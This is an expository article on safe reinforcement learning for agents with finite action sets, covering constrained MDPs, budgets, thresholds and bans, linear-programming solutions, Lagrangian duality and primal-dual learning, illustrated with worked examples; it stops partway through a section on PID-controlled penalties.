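# Safe reinforcement learning with finite action sets: constraints, shields and safety layers for tabular and small-network agents

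## What it means for an agent with a finite set of actions to be safe

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent picks an action, receives an observation from its environment, and looks for the way of acting that brings the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

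Much of the theory concerns small agents, which choose from a finite list of actions (move north, wait, brake) and store what they learn in a table or a small neural network. For these agents, we can define "safe" exactly and often compute whether a given way of acting meets the definition.

### States, actions and learned values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

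The agent tries to maximise its expected return. The return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5 to the return, while at γ = 1 it adds the full 10.

A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning estimates them from experience, without a model of the transition probabilities. A tabular agent keeps one entry per state and action and repeats four steps:

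1. Observe the state s and choose an action a.
2. Execute a, then observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Update the entry: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ), where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in the next state and α is the learning rate.
4. Continue from s′. If s′ ends the episode, the γ term drops out of the update and a new episode begins.

Suppose an entry is 2, the reward is 1, the highest entry in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.35.

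Because of the maximum, the update estimates the value of acting greedily from the next step onwards, whatever rule chose the actions. This is called off-policy learning. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

That proviso forces the agent to try actions that look bad. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Under a softmax rule, it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is a temperature. If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 4, the agent picks the better one about 95% of the time at a temperature of 2 and about 65% of the time at 10. A softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. Some agents learn the scores inside the softmax directly instead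 of using Q-values.

When there are too many states for a table, a network replaces it. *Using Deep Q-Learning to Control Optimization Hyperparameters* (2016) recommends a network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. Training adjusts the weights to move the output for the executed action towards the same target as before. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes lookup tables as exact stores and networks as approximate ones. This difference matters for safety because all states share the network's weights, so an update in one state also shifts the values in states that the agent did not visit. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, note that the convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not carry over in general to such approximations.

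### Why exploration causes harm

An agent with an empty table cannot tell a harmful action from a harmless one until it has tried both. One try is seldom enough, because each update moves an entry only a fraction of the way, and harm that occurs by chance may not appear for many tries. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent typically explores at random and executes undesired actions multiple times on the way to a high reward.

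Exploration can still cause harm once the value table is accurate. In a grid world with four moves, for example, the shortest route may run along a cliff, with one of the moves leading over the edge. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 makes that move by accident on 2.5% of its steps beside the cliff. Over ten such steps, it goes over with probability 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. Q-learning values do not account for future random slips, because the learning target is calculated as if the agent will act greedily from the next step on. The agent can therefore keep preferring the edge route even where a path one row further in would earn more in practice.

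Turning exploration off prevents the dangerous actions that exploration causes, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, warns that a purely greedy agent isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Its value estimates may be wrong, or they may be accurate for a reward function that favors the dangerous action.

### Three ways to state a safety requirement

Geibel and Wysotzki grant that an optimal policy will generally avoid harmful states if harm carries a large negative reward, but they object that the designer still does not know how likely the policy is to enter one. In their example of a chemical plant, the return represents the plant's yield, and it seems inappropriate to them to count an explosion as lost yield, particularly when lives are at stake. They also reject the variance of the return as a measure of danger, because a policy that headed for the harmful states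 as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible.

So the safety requirement has to be stated separately. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. A budget, a threshold and a ban cover most cases for small discrete agents.

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a budget d on expected total cost. Each step produces a cost c(s, a) alongside the reward, and the policy must satisfy E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d. The discount factor for costs can differ from the one for rewards. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) consider this constraint often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses because it limits only an average. In Wachi and colleagues' version, the average also runs over starting states. If nine episodes in ten start where the expected cost is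 0 and the tenth starts where it is 1, the policy meets a budget of 0.1 despite doing badly from one of the starts. Goodall and Belardinelli instead impose their probability limit separately for every initial state.

A threshold limits the probability of ever reaching a bad state: P( s_t is bad for some t ) ≤ δ. This probability does not depend on how long the agent stays in the bad state, but it depends heavily on the time horizon. A risk of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand steps, and failure becomes certain over an unlimited run. A threshold on a task that never ends therefore usually needs a stated number of steps.

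A ban sets the allowed probability of reaching a bad state to zero. An action is then safe only if the agent can keep avoiding bad states afterwards, whatever the environment does, so even a small chance of reaching one makes the action unsafe. A ban may be impossible to meet. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone that shares the sky with other aircraft. If those aircraft behave erratically enough, no action rules out a collision, and the designer has to accept a low risk.

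Both the threshold and the ban can cover rules that depend on past events, such as "never enter the store room before the alarm is off". The designer adds a record of the relevant events to the state, and any state in which the rule has been broken then counts as a bad state like any other.

A small example shows how the three requirements differ. Two robots work near a wet patch of floor, and each step on the patch has an undiscounted cost of 1. Each robot enters the patch at most once per episode.

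| | Episodes with an entry | Steps on the patch per entry | Expected cost | Probability of entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot X | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Robot Y | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a budget of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.05, robot X meets only the threshold and robot Y meets only the budget. Both break a ban on stepping on the patch. A robot that obeyed the ban would also meet the budget and the threshold, but only because the cost includes nothing except steps on the patch. If the cost also included battery use or near misses, a robot could obey the ban and still exceed the budget.

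Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of reaching a bad state never exceeds the expected number of visits to bad states. An undiscounted budget of 0.05 on expected visits therefore guarantees that the probability stays within a threshold of 0.05. The budget is stricter than necessary, however, because it would also exclude robot X, whose actual risk is 0.01. The survey describes the threshold as hard to optimise directly, and most of the work it covers relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

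When a bad state ends the episode, the expected cost can be made equal to the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki do this by assigning a cost of 1 to such an ending and 0 to everything else, so the total cost of an episode is either 0 or 1. Their result requires a cost discount factor of 1. With a factor of 0.9, a policy that is certain to fail after fifty steps has an expected cost of 0.9^50, about 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01.

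### Safety during training and safety of the final policy

A safety requirement can apply to the trained policy, to every policy the agent follows during training, or to both. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by this distinction in a 2024 table. Among the methods that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has a safety guarantee during training, compared with seven of the eight methods for a constraint that must hold with certainty at every step under a fixed limit.

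The kind of safety guarantee an agent can have depends partly on the form of the constraint and more on prior knowledge. An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell in its first episode which action will hurt someone, so safety from the start requires information supplied beforehand. Goodall and Belardinelli show this dependence by offering their method in several modes. When the designer supplies the exact transition probabilities, the agent is safe from the beginning of training. When the agent has to estimate them, the guarantees are statistical, and when it learns the risk directly without a model, the guarantees depend on convergence.

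How much safety during training matters depends on where training takes place. A thousand falls in a simulator only use up some computing time. Krasowski and colleagues see a good deal of potential in methods without formal guarantees where unsafe actions do no major damage, and reserve hard guarantees for cases such as autonomous driving or energy grids. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data takes no unsafe actions during training because it executes nothing, but the resulting policy can still be unsafe.

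### What finite actions make easy, and what they make hard

When an agent has a finite set of actions, a designer can check each one for safety. Krasowski and colleagues write this check as a function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if it can verify that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The actions that return 1 form the safe action set for that state, and the best safe action is the one in this set with the largest Q-value. In a world with 500 states and 4 actions, all the results fit in a table of 2,000 ones and zeros. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can't be checked one by one. To limit an agent to safe continuous actions, the same researchers had to assume that the safe region is a box with the same centre as the full action range.

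The check may reject a safe action because verification is too coarse, but it must never accept an unsafe one. A very coarse check permits so few actions that the agent has little to learn from, and it can leave the agent with no permitted action.

Finite action sets usually have no measure of distance between actions. If a steering angle of 30 degrees is unsafe and 25 is safe, a safety mechanism can correct 30 to 25 with little change to the agent's intention. It can't make a comparable correction to "turn left". A program may store left, right and wait as 0, 1 and 2, but those numbers are labels and don't make right a closer substitute for left than waiting is. Krasowski and colleagues note that methods that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one may have no usable distance function in discrete spaces. All eight general-purpose methods of this type in their survey work on continuous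 actions.

A designer can change a policy by a little or a lot even when the actions are separate, because the probability of choosing each action varies smoothly. The designer cannot move "left" slightly towards "right", but can lower the probability of "left" from 0.30 to 0.05.

### The crossing example

An agent must cross a gap and has two actions. "Short" earns 10 and leads to a fall with probability 0.1. "Long" earns 4 and never leads to a fall. The agent receives the reward when it chooses, so it keeps the 10 even if it falls, but a fall ends the episode. The fall is the bad state, and rewards are not discounted.

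Version A has one crossing and a safety threshold of 0.05. Version B has two crossings in a row and a threshold of 0.10 for the whole episode.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | earns 10, risk 0.10 | earns 19, risk 0.19 |
| Always long | earns 4, risk 0 | earns 8, risk 0 |

The 19 is the 10 from the first crossing plus 0.9 × 10 from the second, which the agent reaches only if it has not fallen. The risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9. An unconstrained Q-learning agent learns to always choose short in both versions and exceeds both thresholds. In Version A, its table ends up with 10 for short and 4 for long. Falls don't affect these values because an episode with a fall has the same return as one without. In Version B, a fall on the first crossing forfeits the second, but this reduces the expected return by only 1, while short gains 6 over long.

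Since a fall ends the episode, the expected number of falls equals the probability of falling. In this example, a budget on expected falls and a threshold of the same size on the probability of falling are therefore the same constraint. A ban on falling permits only the *long* option.

### Where a method can intervene

Researchers classify safe reinforcement learning methods in different ways. Goodall and Belardinelli separate methods that build safety into learning from external mechanisms that change the agent's actions, while *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes reshaping the reward, adding a cost and blocking actions. Classifying methods by where they act in the agent's loop makes it easier to follow what happens inside a small agent.

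A safety method can change the objective. In the crossing example, the designer penalizes each fall or limits the expected number of falls, which lowers the value of the action *short*. The agent needs only a signal for when it falls, but it can still try *short* while it learns.

A safety method can restrict policy updates. Each round of learning proposes a new probability of choosing the action "short", and the method accepts only a limited change whose estimated risk stays within the budget. How safe the intermediate policies are depends on how accurate those estimates are.

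A component outside the learner, often called a shield, can also intervene on the action itself just before execution. It either removes *short* from the list in advance (masking) or lets the agent pick *short* and executes *long* instead (replacement). This can protect the agent starting with its first episode, if someone already knows that the fall probability is 0.1, or at least knows an upper bound on it.

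## Solving a constrained problem when the model is known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can write the constrained MDP as a linear program and solve it before the agent acts, so the agent doesn't have to find a good policy by trial and error. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the theory to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

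### Choosing frequencies instead of a policy

The problem is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected discounted cost within the budget d. The agent starts in state s with probability μ(s). Optimising the action probabilities directly is awkward because the return and cost depend on products of them. Changing the probabilities in the first state alters how often the agent reaches later states, and so how much its choices there affect the return and cost.

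The problem is easier to solve if we optimise how often the agent takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. Each time, the agent receives the reward r(s, a) and incurs the cost c(s, a), so the expected return and expected cost are weighted sums of the occupancies, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and Σ x(s, a) c(s, a).

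Not every list of frequencies is possible, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. This gives one flow equation for each state s:

Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The left side counts how often the agent acts in s. The right side adds the episodes that start in s to the arrivals from other states. The whole linear program is then:

- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
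- subject to the flow equation for every state,
- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,
- and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

For a world with 500 states and 4 actions, the linear program has 2,000 unknowns, 500 flow equations and one cost inequality, which is a small problem for a standard solver. The designer then computes the policy from the solution: π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′). If the agent never visits a state under this solution, the denominator is zero and the policy is undefined there. A cautious action is a sensible default for such a state, since the agent could still reach it if the model is slightly wrong.

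Many authors multiply x by 1 − γ so that the frequencies sum to 1. They then have to multiply the budget by the same factor. Kushwaha and colleagues scale the frequencies but not the budget, so a programmer who copied their version with γ = 0.99 would allow 100 times the intended cost.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that an agent with a memory can do no better than one whose choice depends only on the current state. Applying the division rule to the frequencies of any policy, however much history it uses, gives a memoryless policy. The flow equations under this new policy have only one solution, so it has the same frequencies as the original, and therefore the same reward and cost.

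Version B of the crossing is a small example of this. Suppose the agent tosses a coin before setting out and uses the result to choose the same way at both crossings, so it has to remember the toss. It takes the short way at the first crossing with frequency 0.5. One in ten of those attempts ends in a fall, so the agent reaches the second crossing with frequency 0.95 and takes the short way there with frequency 0.45. A memoryless agent has the same frequencies if it takes the short way with probability 0.5 at the first crossing and 0.45/0.95, or about 47%, at the second. Both agents earn 13.5 with a risk of 0.095.

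### The crossing as a linear program

Version A has one state and two unknowns, the frequencies x(short) and x(long). The expected cost of *short* is 0.1 falls. The program maximises 10 x(short) + 4 x(long), where the two frequencies sum to 1 and 0.1 x(short) ≤ 0.05. Choosing *short* more often always raises the expected reward, so the agent should choose it as often as the budget permits, which is half the time. This policy earns 7 on average, at an expected cost of 0.05 falls. The only deterministic policy that meets the budget is "always long", which earns 4.

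In Version B, the flow equation for the second crossing sets its total frequency to 1 − 0.1 x₁(short), because the agent reaches it unless it falls at the first. The budget of 0.10 becomes x₁(short) + x₂(short) ≤ 1, and the expected reward is 8 + 5.6 x₁(short) + 6 x₂(short). Choosing short gains more at the second crossing because a fall there loses no later reward. The best policy therefore chooses long at the first crossing and short at the second. It earns an expected reward of 14, uses the whole budget and is deterministic.

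### How much randomness the optimum needs

Even a single constraint can require an optimal policy to randomise, although Kushwaha and colleagues write that this may be necessary "if multiple constraints are present". In Version A, the budget falls between the amounts the two deterministic policies use, so only a mixture of them can use it exactly.

The number of constraints limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. If a linear program of this kind has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of equations and inequalities (leaving out the x ≥ 0 conditions). With M cost constraints, that limit is the number of states plus M. Each state the agent visits has at least one action with positive frequency, so at most M additional actions can have positive frequency. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*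 proves, in a more general setting, that some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, obtained a similar limit for long-run averages, where the policy randomises in at most as many states as there are constraints. In the world with 500 states and one budget, some optimal policy therefore has a fixed action in at least 499 states.

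Even that one random choice can be unwelcome. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises the problem of accountability, since it is hard to explain to the public that a vehicle chose its manoeuvre at random. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the computation much harder. The same post shows that even deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

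The proof turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip through a network that visits each of N points exactly once, into a constrained MDP. The points become states, the links become actions, and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves the starting point. Its discounted return equals 1/(1 − γ^N) only if it comes back every N steps, and a deterministic agent can do that only by following such a round trip. An upper and a lower constraint hold the return to this value. Any method that could quickly decide whether a deterministic policy can meet both constraints would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

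Ross shows that when there is a single constraint on a long-run average, a round-robin type of policy, which changes over time but never randomises, is also optimal. An agent that faces Version A repeatedly could go short in every odd-numbered episode and long in every even-numbered one. It would average a reward of 7 and a risk of 0.05, although each odd-numbered episode would carry a risk of 0.10.

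### Turning the budget into a price

The other standard approach replaces the budget with a penalty. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost using a Lagrange multiplier λ, the price per unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = expected return − λ · (expected cost − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so it does not affect which policy is best. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, which standard Q-learning can solve. Penalties are appealing largely for this reason.

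In Version A, a penalty of λ per fall makes *short* worth 10 − 0.1λ, while *long* stays at 4. The two are equal at λ = 60. Below 60, a greedy agent always takes *short* and has twice the allowed risk. Above 60, it always takes *long* and earns 4 when it could have earned 7. At exactly 60, its behaviour depends on how the programmer chose to break ties. Picking at random would give the right policy here, but only because this threshold happens to require an even split. With a threshold of 0.03, the agent should take *short* 30% of the time, and a random tie-break would still choose it 50% of the time. So no fixed penalty reliably leads a greedy agent to the optimum.

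Version B comes out differently.

| Price per fall | What a greedy agent does | Expected reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 55.6 | short, then short | 19 | 0.19 |
| 55.6 to 60 | long, then short | 14 | 0.10 |
| above 60 | long, then long | 8 | 0 |

Any penalty strictly inside the middle band produces the optimal policy. A fixed penalty can therefore work if some deterministic policy happens to meet the threshold exactly and the designer finds the right band. If the threshold were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the optimum would be an equal mixture of the policies in the last two rows, earning 11, and no fixed penalty would make that mixture the only policy that maximizes the penalized return.

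The band is also hard to find. In this example it is narrow, and its edges depend on the fall probability and the rewards at both crossings. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, because no simple relation connects a weight to the final policy's cost. Methods that adjust λ while the agent learns are meant to avoid this tuning.

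### Why the right price is not enough

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, let g(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. If a policy satisfies the constraint, the penalty subtracted from its reward is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Therefore g(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward that any policy satisfying the constraint can achieve. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best achievable reward.

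In Version A, g(λ) is 10 − 0.05λ for λ ≤ 60 and 4 + 0.05λ for λ ≥ 60. Its minimum is 7, at λ = 60, the same value the linear program gave. Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero in general if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly (Slater's condition). In Version A, "always long" is such a policy.

Strong duality is not obvious here, because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property can have a duality gap. The proof uses the occupancy measure. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets, the result still satisfies the flow equations, so it belongs to some policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget. In Version A, it is 4 + 60d for budgets d up to 0.1 and stays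 at 10 afterwards. The multiplier of 60 is the slope of the first part, where each extra percentage point of permitted risk raises the best achievable reward by 0.6. If the agent could not randomise, the best achievable reward would stay at 4 until the budget reached 0.1, then jump to 10. The dual bound at a budget of 0.05 would still be 7, so there would be a gap of 3.

A total ban on risk fails Slater's condition because no policy has a risk below zero. A finite MDP still has no duality gap, because the constrained problem is a linear program, and the primal and dual optimal values are equal for every linear program that has an optimal solution. With any multiplier above 60, a greedy agent always goes long, which is the best policy under the ban.

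Uncertainty about the model is a bigger threat to strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example where a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy has to satisfy the constraint in the worst case. The example has a nonzero duality gap, which closes when the interval shrinks to a single value. The averaging argument no longer holds because the worst case can differ from policy to policy.

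Constrained MDPs have zero duality gap, but finding the best Lagrange multiplier and then solving the resulting ordinary MDP may not give the optimal policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that in some very simple problems, no weighted sum of rewards can single out the optimal policy. The same four researchers had proved the zero duality gap two years earlier.

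One example is an agent that monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base R0. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The optimal policy picks between the two available moves at random and spends a third of its time in each place.

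The agent now receives a reward of 1 at the base and rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base under the best policy, which leaves too little time for the two regions together. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both weights equal 1, every location gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, not only the right one.

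The two results are compatible because a zero duality gap guarantees that the optimal multiplier gives the right value, but not that every policy maximising the Lagrangian at that multiplier satisfies the constraint. In Version A, three policies have a Lagrangian value of 7 at λ = 60. The optimal half-and-half policy earns a reward of 7 with no penalty. "Always short" earns 10 minus a penalty of 3 for exceeding the risk limit, and "always long" earns 4 plus a bonus of 3 for staying below it.

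Such ties always occur when the constrained optimum has to randomise. Fixing the multiplier gives an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, so at the optimal multiplier some deterministic policy must tie with the randomised one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but only the even mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Likewise, in Version A, the half-and-half policy is the only one for which changing the multiplier cannot lower the Lagrangian.

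Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by adding the multiplier λ to the state. The agent first learns a good policy for every value of λ. Then, as it acts, λ rises after a stretch in which the agent missed a requirement and falls after a stretch in which it did better than required, so λ tracks how far behind the agent is. In the monitoring problem, the agent switched between policies that were each wrong, but its time in R1 averaged the required third over 1,000 stretches of ten steps. The researchers prove that the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one, and that the reward comes within a margin of the optimum that shrinks as the step size of the λ update gets smaller.

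That guarantee holds only in the long run. Suppose a greedy agent repeats Version A with the penalty per fall starting at zero, as in their algorithm, and the number of falls minus 0.05 added to it after each episode. The agent chooses short every time until the penalty reaches 60, which takes about 1,200 episodes and leads to about 120 falls. A designer who knows the model can avoid most of this by starting the penalty near 60. An agent that can randomise doesn't need a changing penalty, because the linear program gives the optimal probabilities directly.

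### Rare disasters and unsafe starts

All of this assumes that a budget on expected cost is the right requirement, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A policy that does 1,000 units of damage once in 10,000 episodes and a policy that does 0.1 units in every episode both have an expected cost of 0.1, so they count the same toward the linear program's cost constraint.

An expected budget also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states. In the right-hand state, the agent gains 1 on both the objective and the constrained signal whatever it does. In the left-hand state, it can stay and gain nothing, or move, which gains 1 on the objective and loses 1 on the constrained signal. Only the first step counts, and the constrained signal must average at least zero. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must never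 move. If a quarter start on the right, it should move from the left a third of the time, and if half do, it should always move. The agent faces the same choice on the left in each case, and it behaves worse there only because gains in other episodes offset the losses.

Bellman's principle of optimality requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a problem with constraints on expected frequencies can have a single optimal policy, and that this policy can violate the principle. Constraints on each individual run do not have this defect.

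The usual response is to choose a cost whose average is worth limiting. Geibel and Wysotzki use a cost of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of failure, so the linear program limits that probability. They add an extra state that the agent enters after a bad state and never leaves, and they assign the cost of 1 to entering it. An episode can therefore incur the cost only once, and an agent that starts in a bad state correctly has a risk of 1.

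Limiting the probability of disaster answers the first complaint better than the second. Rare disasters are no longer overlooked, because the budget directly limits how often they happen. If some disasters are much worse than others, the designer can give each kind its own threshold, and each threshold adds at most one more randomised action. But the probability is still an average over starting states and the agent's random choices. In Version A, half the episodes carry a risk of 0.10 and the other half carry none.

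The reply also depends on leaving the cost undiscounted. With a cost discount factor of γ, a budget of d only guarantees that the probability of failing within the first T steps is at most d/γ^T. For γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.05, this bound is about 0.14 at 100 steps and reaches 1 at about 300, after which it guarantees nothing.

Discounting also changes the agent's behaviour, because later failures count for less. Suppose a fall at the second crossing of Version B counts as 0.9 instead of 1. The policy "long, then short" then has a discounted risk of 0.09, which is below the limit of 0.10, so the linear program uses the remaining 0.01 by going short at the first crossing about 11% of the time. The agent earns about 14.5 instead of 14, but its true risk is 0.11, above the limit the designer meant to set.

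The designer cannot always fix this by changing only the cost's discount factor, because an occupancy measure has a single discount factor built in. If the designer discounts rewards by 0.9 per step but does not discount failures, the two totals need different occupancy measures, and the simple linear program no longer covers both. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 result by Eugene Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors.

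For tasks that end, the simplest solution is to discount neither rewards nor costs. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* shows that the linear program still gives the optimal value for undiscounted totals, and that randomised memoryless policies are sufficient. If the rewards have to stay discounted, the designer can use a separate frequency for each time step, as *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) does for episodes of fixed length. Each step's reward and cost can then have any weight. This makes the program larger, since 500 states over 50 steps become 25,000.

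Another option is to add the cost so far to the state, so that the agent can react to what has already happened in the episode. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses this to handle limits on the expected cost, the probability of exceeding the budget, and the average cost of the worst episodes. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Aivar Sootla and colleagues in 2022 set the reward to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded the budget, to try to keep each run within it with probability one. For a tabular agent with whole-number costs and a budget of 5 steps on a wet floor, tracking the remaining budget makes the table about six times as large.

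Tracking helps when costs build up gradually and the agent can still change course. It doesn't help in the crossing example, where the count stays at zero until the fall that ends the episode. A penalty of minus infinity for that fall would turn the threshold into a ban, and the agent would always take the long route. Limiting the risk of each decision without forbidding all risk requires knowing that risk in every state and enforcing the limit at run time, as a probabilistic shield does.

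## Learning within a budget when the model is unknown

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities or the costs cannot write down the linear program from the previous section. It has to estimate these quantities by acting, and it may exceed the budget while learning.

### Adjusting the price during learning

A primal-dual algorithm learns the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ, the price per unit of cost, at the same time. It starts with a price of zero and repeats four steps:

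1. Improve the policy on the combined reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost per episode.
3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (estimated cost − d)), where d is the budget and η is the step size.
4. Return to step 1 with the new price.

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below. Step 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning, so it works with a table or a network. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) write in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that practitioners prefer such algorithms to linear programming because of this flexibility and because they need little computation. In the standard version they describe, step 1 multiplies each action's probability by exp(η Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under the combined reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A greedy learner instead switches straight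 to the best policy for the current multiplier.

Suppose a greedy agent faces Version A of the crossing with a step size of 100 and an exact estimate of its expected falls. Choosing *short* gives 0.1 expected falls, which is 0.05 over the budget, so the penalty per fall rises by 5 each episode. *Short* stays the better choice until the penalty reaches 60, so the agent chooses it in all of the first 12 episodes, each time at twice the permitted risk.

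When the penalty per unit of risk is 60, the two options tie. If the agent then chooses *short*, the penalty rises to 65, the agent switches to *long*, and the penalty drops back to 60. If it chooses *long* at the tie, the penalty moves between 55 and 60. Either way, the agent alternates between the two options from then on. The average of its policies approaches the right one, half *short* and half *long*, but its latest policy is always wrong, because it either carries a risk of 0.10 or earns 4 when 7 was possible.

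A smaller step size doesn't help, because the agent still alternates once the penalty reaches 60. Noise in the cost estimate makes the problem worse. An agent that estimates the cost from a single episode records either one fall or none, so at η = 100 the penalty rises by 95 or drops by 5.

A learner that changes its policy gradually also overshoots. It keeps raising the probability of *short* as long as the Lagrange multiplier is below 60, so by the time the multiplier reaches 60, the learner chooses *short* much more than half the time. The multiplier keeps rising, the probability of *short* falls below half, and the multiplier then stays too high for a while.

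Müller and colleagues observed these swings in a randomly generated constrained MDP with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and one constraint. They made the reward and the constraint conflict because otherwise an agent could easily satisfy the constraint and nothing would oscillate. The plain primal-dual algorithm showed no sign of settling and kept returning to policies that violated the constraint. Changing the learning rate altered the speed of the swings but not their size.

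### Damping the oscillation

The simplest remedy is to deploy the average of all the policies so far. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one of its past policies at random and follows it to the end. In the first 1,012 episodes of Version A, the agent went short 512 times, so the average policy has a risk of 0.0506. This corrects the deployed policy but doesn't make the training episodes safer. It also requires storing the past policies if they are networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour.

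Regularisation also makes the latest policy converge. Müller and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian, each weighted by a small number τ. The first is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are and discourages the agent from jumping to a deterministic policy. The second is half the square of the Lagrange multiplier λ, which pulls the multiplier towards zero, so that each update starts from (1 − ητ)λ instead of λ, where η is the step size. The regularised problem has a single solution, and the policy and multiplier converge towards it when the steps are small enough. Müller and colleagues prove that the latest policy comes as close as desired to the true optimum if τ and η are small enough.

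For any fixed τ, however, the solution is slightly off, because the multiplier λ stops changing when the excess cost equals τλ rather than zero. In Version A with τ = 0.0001, λ settles near 60, and the agent settles at a risk of 0.056 and goes short 56% of the time. With τ = 0.001, λ never gets past 50, and the agent settles on always going short. The designer can correct a small error of this kind by setting a stricter threshold, which would be 0.044 in the first case.

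Adam Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020 to set the price with a PID controller, the feedback rule that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the current cost minus the budget, the price is:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of all e so far) + K_D · (latest rise in cost))

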